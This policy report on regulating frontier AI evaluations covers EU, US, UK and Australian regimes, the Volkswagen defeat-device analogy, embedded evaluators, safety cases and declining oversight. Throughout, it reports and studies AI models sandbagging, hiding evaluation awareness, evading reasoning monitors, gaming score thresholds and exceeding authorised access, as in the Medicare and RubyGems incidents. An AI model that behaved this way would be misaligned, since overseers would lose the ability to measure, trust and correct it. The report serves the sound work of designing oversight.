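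The British arrangement is not based on statute either. AISI cannot require a developer to submit a model or withhold one from release, but it can advise the developer, inform the government and publish what it finds. AISI treats good elicitation as necessary for accurate claims about risk thresholds and has standardised its elicitation experiments across its teams.

Because no statute governs its work, AISI could redesign its cyber tests within weeks of the July incident without waiting for anyone to amend a rule. But it also cannot insist on seeing a model's full reasoning, and this lack of access limited its study of cheating. The European Commission could demand that access under its July regulation.

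### Australia's proposal

On November 10, 2026, Australia announced plans for six duties on frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that the government was responding to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service. Developers would have to assess risks, report incidents and disclose their safety frameworks. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that they would also have to let independent evaluators test their models, and that the regulator could penalise those that break the rules.

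None of this is law yet. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government has set no date for introducing it. The announcement also does not specify what should happen after a bad evaluation result.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Who must evaluate | What follows from the result | Sandbagging, awareness or elicitation in the text | The authority's own tests |
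|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | The provider | Provider must reduce systemic risks | None in Article 55 | Yes, with access up to employee level |
| EU Code of Practice | In use; voluntary | The signatory, usually with outside evaluators | Release only if risks are acceptable | All three | Through the Act |
| California SB 53 | In force | The developer, by its own method | Whatever its published framework provides | None; covers some deception as an incident | No |
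| New York RAISE Act | Signed; applies from January 2027 | The developer, by its own method | Whatever its published framework provides | Close to California's | No |
| US federal testing | Voluntary | Nobody | No power to block release | Framework unpublished in September | Yes, by agreement |
| UK AISI | Voluntary; no statute | Nobody | Advice to developers and government | No legal text; all three in AISI's research | Yes, by agreement |
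| Australia | Proposed | Independent evaluators | Not specified | No bill yet | Not specified |

### The cost of each error

A false pass occurs when a dangerous model gets a reassuring result and the company releases it with weak safeguards. A false alarm occurs when the company puts strong safeguards on a harmless model, which may delay a useful product or make it refuse legitimate requests from biologists and security researchers. The company can usually correct a false alarm by loosening the safeguards, but it may be unable to correct a false pass, especially if it has published the model's weights and people have copied them.

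The right decision depends on the relative size of these costs. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous after it has passed its tests, and let C be the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of a false alarm. If the safeguards work, they are worth imposing when

p × C > 1 − p.

In the earlier example of a concealing model, p stayed at 5% after a pass if the test caught no such models, and fell to about 1% if it caught four out of five. After a pass on the first test, safeguards are worthwhile if a false pass is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. After a pass on the second, they are worthwhile only if it is more than 95 times as bad. The better test would change the decision only if the ratio were between 19 and 95, because below 19 safeguards were not worthwhile even before the test, and above 95 they are still worthwhile after a pass.

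Few regulators could put a number on C, and a developer's estimate may be lower than the public's. A false alarm mostly hurts the developer, through lost sales and delays, while a false pass would also harm many other people. This is a reason to be wary of letting the developer alone decide how much uncertainty to accept.

A safety margin reduces false passes but increases false alarms. Suppose a company's safeguards apply to models that can solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks. One model can solve 45% but games the test and scores 32%, a gap of 13 points, the same as Oak's in the auditing game. With a margin of 5 points, the company applies the safeguards to models that score at least 35%, and misses this one. With a margin of 10 points, the threshold drops to 30%, so the safeguards cover this model but also one that scores 31% and can do no better.

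No fixed margin works against a model that can control its score. Some models can already aim for a target accuracy when told to, and a model could learn the thresholds in training because California makes companies publish their frameworks. It would then need to score only slightly below the level at which the company acts. A margin protects much better against weak elicitation than against deliberate sandbagging.

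### Which regimes each kind of gaming would mislead

Sandbagging would do the most damage where a low capability score reduces a company's duties. OpenAI's thresholds work this way, as do the Code's tiers and its exemptions from outside evaluation and from securing the weights. The Code is better protected because it names sandbagging and requires elicitation meant to overcome it. Sandbagging could also mislead AISI and CAISI in their own tests, and the public might trust a mistaken reassurance from a government body more than one from the developer.

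Altered behaviour mainly affects judgements about whether humans could lose control of a model and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The Code requires signatories to assess loss of control as a separate risk, so a model that behaves well only in tests could wrongly pass. A model that behaves recklessly because it believes it is in a simulation could instead trigger restrictions that its behaviour in real use would not justify, although the July incidents show how risky it is to assume that it would behave better in real use. Cheating also tends to cause false alarms because it inflates capability scores.

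SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on the developer's own tests, including any errors in them. If a model hides an ability from the developer, the developer will report in its public summary that the ability is absent, and will still be following its framework when it releases the model. Disclosure lets outsiders criticise weak methods, but a summary may not describe the elicitation in enough detail for that. Disclosure helps more when a developer is careless or dishonest than when a model has fooled a careful developer.

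Australia's plan for independent evaluators would reduce the developer's conflict of interest, but a model can fool an independent tester just as easily. In the auditing game, the testers had no stake in the models and still misjudged four of the five before they were allowed to train the models. If the Australian bill provides for independence but doesn't let evaluators train the models they test, they could produce the same false passes as the developers.

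## What else regulators can ask for, and what it would show

Car regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently during its test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described the mechanism in a notice of violation on September 18, 2015. The software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. It let the emission controls work fully during the test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at 10 to 40 times the permitted level.

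The EPA's notice covered about 482,000 cars. When Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in January 2017, the US Justice Department put the American total at about 590,000, which included cars with a larger engine. Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million.

### How road tests exposed the software

Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads and published the results in May 2014. One Volkswagen exceeded the American limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, from a different manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit, so road conditions alone were a poor explanation for Volkswagen's results.

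The measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause. According to the EPA, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It admitted to the software only after the EPA and California's regulator made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

The European Union was already preparing a road test, and its member states had approved the measuring procedure in May 2015. After the scandal they added binding limits. From September 2017, new diesel models could emit no more than 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, which was 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. In January 2020 the road limit fell to 120 milligrams, or 1.5 times the laboratory limit. The remaining 40-milligram difference allowed for errors in the portable instruments.

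### Where the comparison fails

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code and question the people responsible. A language model can learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it. Its developer may then know no more about it than the regulator does, in which case questioning the developer would not reveal it.

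Exhaust is also easy to measure. A car that emits fifteen times the limit does so on almost any trip, and an instrument in the tailpipe records it. If a model misbehaves in one job out of 100,000, an observer would have to watch about 300,000 jobs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A hidden ability is even harder to detect, because a model that never uses its hacking skill leaves nothing to measure. Road testing is therefore a good guide to how regulators can catch models that behave well only in tests, but it is of little help with models that hide their abilities (sandbagging).

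### Access to a model's internals and training

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers need much more than a model's answers. At a minimum, it asks for the unedited chain of thought, the ability to train the model further, versions with reduced safeguards, and the model's internal activations. If a developer has a way to reduce its model's awareness of being tested, outside testers should have access to it too.

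The case rests partly on an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and watched what it did next. When they removed thoughts about being evaluated, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both results suggest that o3 misbehaves less when it thinks about being evaluated, and the first suggests that the unedited test showed little more than half of the misbehaviour. Removing a thought about testing may also remove some of the caution that came with it, so awareness may not account for the whole difference. Still, a tester with only black-box access could not have run the experiment.

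Reading the chain of thought is not enough either, because a model can recognize an evaluation without saying so. Anthropic's examination of Mythos Preview, cited by Apollo Research, found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5% and stated awareness at 0.8%. IAPS reports that in AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

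Training access is most useful against sandbagging, because testers can use it to train a suspect model on one correct demonstration. None of this access does much about cheating, which testers usually find by reading transcripts and correct by fixing the task. It also can't make a test reliable if the model still recognizes the test after steering.

The main drawback of deep access is security, because each additional group that has it is another route by which someone could steal the model. Apollo Research, a testing organisation with an interest in wider access, accepts that such work may need isolated environments that companies have yet to build. Its most useful proposal for a regulator is a parity rule, which would give outside evaluators access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it. The rule does not have to name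 particular techniques, so it would not go out of date as methods change. But it would not help outsiders use a method that the company has not used itself. The European Commission can already demand employee-level access. For the United States, IAPS proposes that Congress fund outside evaluators and consider requiring companies to give them secure access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Even full access to a finished model comes too late to prevent harm during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company's staff may use a model long before its release, and that a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks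 also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get "employee-like access", because Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four organisations: METR and Apollo Research, which already test models from outside; Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings.

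| Evaluator | Host | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff assess risks | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff spend four months on whether models work against their developers' control | Redactions; restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| METR | OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
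| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Redactions; nothing published about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyses model internals to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The right to publish differs from one agreement to the next. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined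 to confirm something. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public as essential.

The most serious restriction is in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about it. The public would therefore not hear about risks that arise before release, which are a large part of the case for embedding evaluators. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the unredacted findings, and a regulator could ask for them too. Companies redact reports mainly to keep secrets from competitors and attackers, which is a weak reason to withhold the full findings from a regulator that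 must keep them confidential.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the company has not delivered it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It has also made a request that could delay bad news. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

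Outside evaluators are also only partly independent. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### What METR could see that the public could not

METR's first large assessment at Anthropic, published on November 5, shows both the value and the weakness of inside access. In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. METR also read the private version of that report. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading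 indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. It also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, but it would have given readers a different impression. Laws that require only a published summary would not have revealed that the models may have crossed the threshold.

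Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. The report adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts would want to check it.

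Embedded evaluators can study how a model behaves in the company's daily work, where there is less to suggest that it is being tested. They can also compare versions from different stages of training. An ability that grew steadily and then vanished would need explaining. But embedded evaluators rely heavily on the company's own monitors and records, so a model that has evaded those may mislead the evaluators too.

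### Observation after release and reports of incidents

The closest equivalent to the road test is watching models in real use. NIST (2026) gives as reasons for this the need to confirm that a system works as expected in real conditions, track unforeseen outputs, and notice unexpected consequences when people use it in new settings. It also finds that validated methods, and even a common vocabulary, are still at an early stage.

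Real use produces far more data than any test. A model that handles a million jobs a day completes three million in three days. If a monitor that catches every case of misconduct finds none in those jobs, that is enough to put the model's rate of misconduct below about one in a million. If the monitor catches only one case in ten, the bound is one in 100,000, still about a thousand times tighter than the bound from 300 clean test runs. These figures describe only the jobs people actually give the model, so they don't show whether it would sabotage safety research if it has never had the chance.

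Observation is most useful against models that behave well only in tests. It is less useful against sandbagging, since an ability can stay unused for months until somebody finds the right prompt. It can reveal cheating on real tasks, such as a coding agent that disables a check instead of fixing a bug, if customers look closely enough. Observation also reduces users' privacy, because a person or a program has to read their conversations. When a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can observe most of its use or recall the copies.

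Incident reports depend on somebody noticing the incident. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service for distributing software, in May 2026, and that outside researchers discovered this only months later. In AISI's July incident, an alert about network traffic came three days after the activity began. TRENDS Research, a think tank, describes the OECD's work on a common format for such reports, which would make it easier to spot a fault that several companies have each seen once. A regulator should also ask how much work the models were doing, because ten incidents in a thousand jobs call for a different response than ten in a billion.

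### Safety cases that explain why a result is believable

A regulator can also require the developer to defend its test results in a safety case, with evidence for each step of the argument. For a low score on a biology evaluation, there might be four steps:

1. The test covers the abilities that a person would need from the model to cause the harm.
2. The testers drew out at least as much ability as a determined attacker could.
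3. The model was not sandbagging, according to methods that have caught a known share of sandbagging model organisms.
4. The result also holds for the version that people will use, with the tools they will have.

Written out this way, the argument shows a reviewer where to push. It also shows how quickly confidence shrinks. If the developer is 90% sure of each step, given that the previous ones hold, the chance that all four hold is

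0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

If a step fails, the model may still be harmless, but this argument would no longer show that it is. The third step is currently the weakest, because methods for detecting trained sandbagging have a poor record.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's relevant evaluations, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR would have had much less to criticise if Anthropic had only stated that the risk was "very low".

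Apollo Research's work at OpenAI has a similar structure and will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed one. The fourth claim will be hard to defend for GPT-6 Astra, which can evade monitors of its reasoning when told to.

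Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the science is ready for anyone to "verify" or "audit" such claims. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to be proved false. Cotra would have companies share the underlying evidence first, so that standards can develop from open argument. This is a strong objection to treating a signed safety case as a certificate, but a weaker one to requiring the document, since a developer that has to write down why it trusts a test gives its critics something specific to dispute. A safety case does not itself detect any kind of gaming, and it takes skilled people's time on both sides.

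### Safeguards that apply unless the developer rules out the ability

A rule could require safeguards for every model in a broad class, without waiting for proof of danger, and let the developer apply for an exemption. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar when it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology without definitive evidence. Volkswagen's admission supports this approach, because the company could prolong the discussion while its cars had approval but gave an explanation once approval depended on it.

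The default weakens the effect of sandbagging, because a low score no longer removes the safeguards by itself. But the class needs a boundary that a model cannot easily game. This could be training compute, or general ability in areas such as programming, where the developer wants high scores and customers would notice poor work.

The default also restricts harmless models. Suppose 20 models fall under it and four of them have the dangerous ability. An exemption procedure frees 12 of the 16 harmless models but also frees one dangerous one. It avoids 12 false alarms but allows one false pass, so it is worth having only if a false pass is less than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If the ability is helping with a biological weapon, most regulators would probably judge a false pass far worse than that and demand a stricter procedure. For routine cyber tasks they might not, especially since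 filters on those tasks also obstruct people who defend networks.

Safeguards can also fail, as AISI's tests have shown, and filters on users' requests do not stop a model from causing harm unasked. For that risk, the default would have to be containment, restricted permissions and live monitoring, on the assumption that the model may misbehave. AISI adopted this assumption for its own tests after July.

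### Whether these sources of evidence will last

Most of these measures depend on being able to see what a model is doing. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 paper by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI, examines how long that will remain possible. It draws on a review of the research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. The paper identifies more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate, and concludes that it probably will unless developers act to preserve it.

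UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says existing techniques largely work well for today's systems. They work because today's models happen to reason mostly in readable text, store their memories as text and have only a limited ability to game evaluations. A new design could let a model reason entirely in internal numbers, without writing anything down. Experts disagree about whether such designs will replace current ones.

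*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) reports that evaluation gaming is already threatening the validity of some alignment audits. White-box access is the obvious fallback. Some companies are starting to use simple probes in their products, but more advanced techniques remain too immature for most decisions about safety. This is a problem for Apollo Research's proposal, because access to activations lets testers use the best available methods but doesn't make those methods reliable. Access may still be worth securing now, because researchers need access to frontier models to improve the methods.

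Events since May fit the warning about chains of thought. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests, based on GPT-6 Astra's skill at avoiding monitoring, that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If they keep getting harder to monitor, a regulator would struggle to confirm that they are getting safer. O'Keefe and Winter therefore argue that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise the systems. IAPS proposes minimum standards for readable reasoning, with a way to verify that developers comply.

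Such a standard could mean giving up a lot of capability if unreadable designs turn out to be much more capable, and a company that followed it alone might lose business to one that did not. An easier first step is to require measurement. AISI warns that nobody routinely tracks many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some of them could disappear unnoticed. For each new model, developers could report how much it can do without written reasoning and how often monitors catch known misbehaviour.

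### Whether evaluations are still good enough

Defenders of evaluations can cite OpenAI's decision to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on September 28, 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Any gaming of the tests was not enough for the model to pass. No one has established that a model sandbags spontaneously in routine evaluations, so it would also be premature to treat every low score as worthless.

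The example supports using evaluations to stop a release more than it supports using them to approve one. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company reports that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. According to its system card, it also showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be better behaved than the shelved model, but its better results are harder to interpret than the earlier failure.

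Repeated testing adds a further problem. Suppose a test misses a particular fault 20% of the time, and a developer retrains and retests a model until it passes, without ever removing the fault. If the misses are independent, the chance that one of the first five versions passes is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Developers do try to remove the faults they find, so this is an extreme case. But a regulator who sees only the final passing result cannot tell whether the developer fixed the faults or the model passed by chance, and should also ask for the results from the versions that failed.

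### Whether governments should be able to stop training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. It would also let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

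The Volkswagen case supports part of this, since regulators used their power to refuse approval to get an explanation they had not got from measurements alone. Recent AI practice supports it too, because OpenAI decides how much access its evaluators get, Anthropic decides which of METR's evidence the public sees, and the US government has no power to block a release. A waiting period would also give evaluators time to work, although 90 days is shorter than Apollo Research's four-month pilot.

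Legal power does not solve the problem of evidence, however. If the government may block training only when an evaluation shows danger, a model that games the evaluation will escape the law as easily as a company's policy. The power would do more if a developer had to justify continuing when the evidence was unclear, but officials could then delay harmless work on suspicion alone. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it is meant to restrain. Amodei does run one of the few companies that could easily afford to comply. But the plan would bind Anthropic too, and a law could exempt smaller developers, as California's does through its revenue threshold.

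### Whether to rely on society's defences instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

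Resilience has a clear advantage over every form of testing because it works even if a model has gamed its evaluation. A patched server, for example, is just as hard to break into if the attacking model sandbagged its tests. The incidents of 2026 are mixed evidence for relying on resilience. An alert maintainer stopped Mythos 5's malicious code in July, but in an earlier case nobody intervened before 15 systems had installed a package the model uploaded. No technical barrier backed up the maintainer, which is a reason to build such barriers but also suggests that few exist.

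Some defences also take longer to build than a model takes to train. Software companies can distribute a patch within days, but vaccine factories and hospital capacity take years, so governments have to decide in advance which dangers to prepare for. Evaluations can help with that decision even when they cannot show that a model is safe. If a model completes a simulated attack without cheating, defenders know that such attacks are now possible, and that warning is just as useful if the model was deliberately underperforming.
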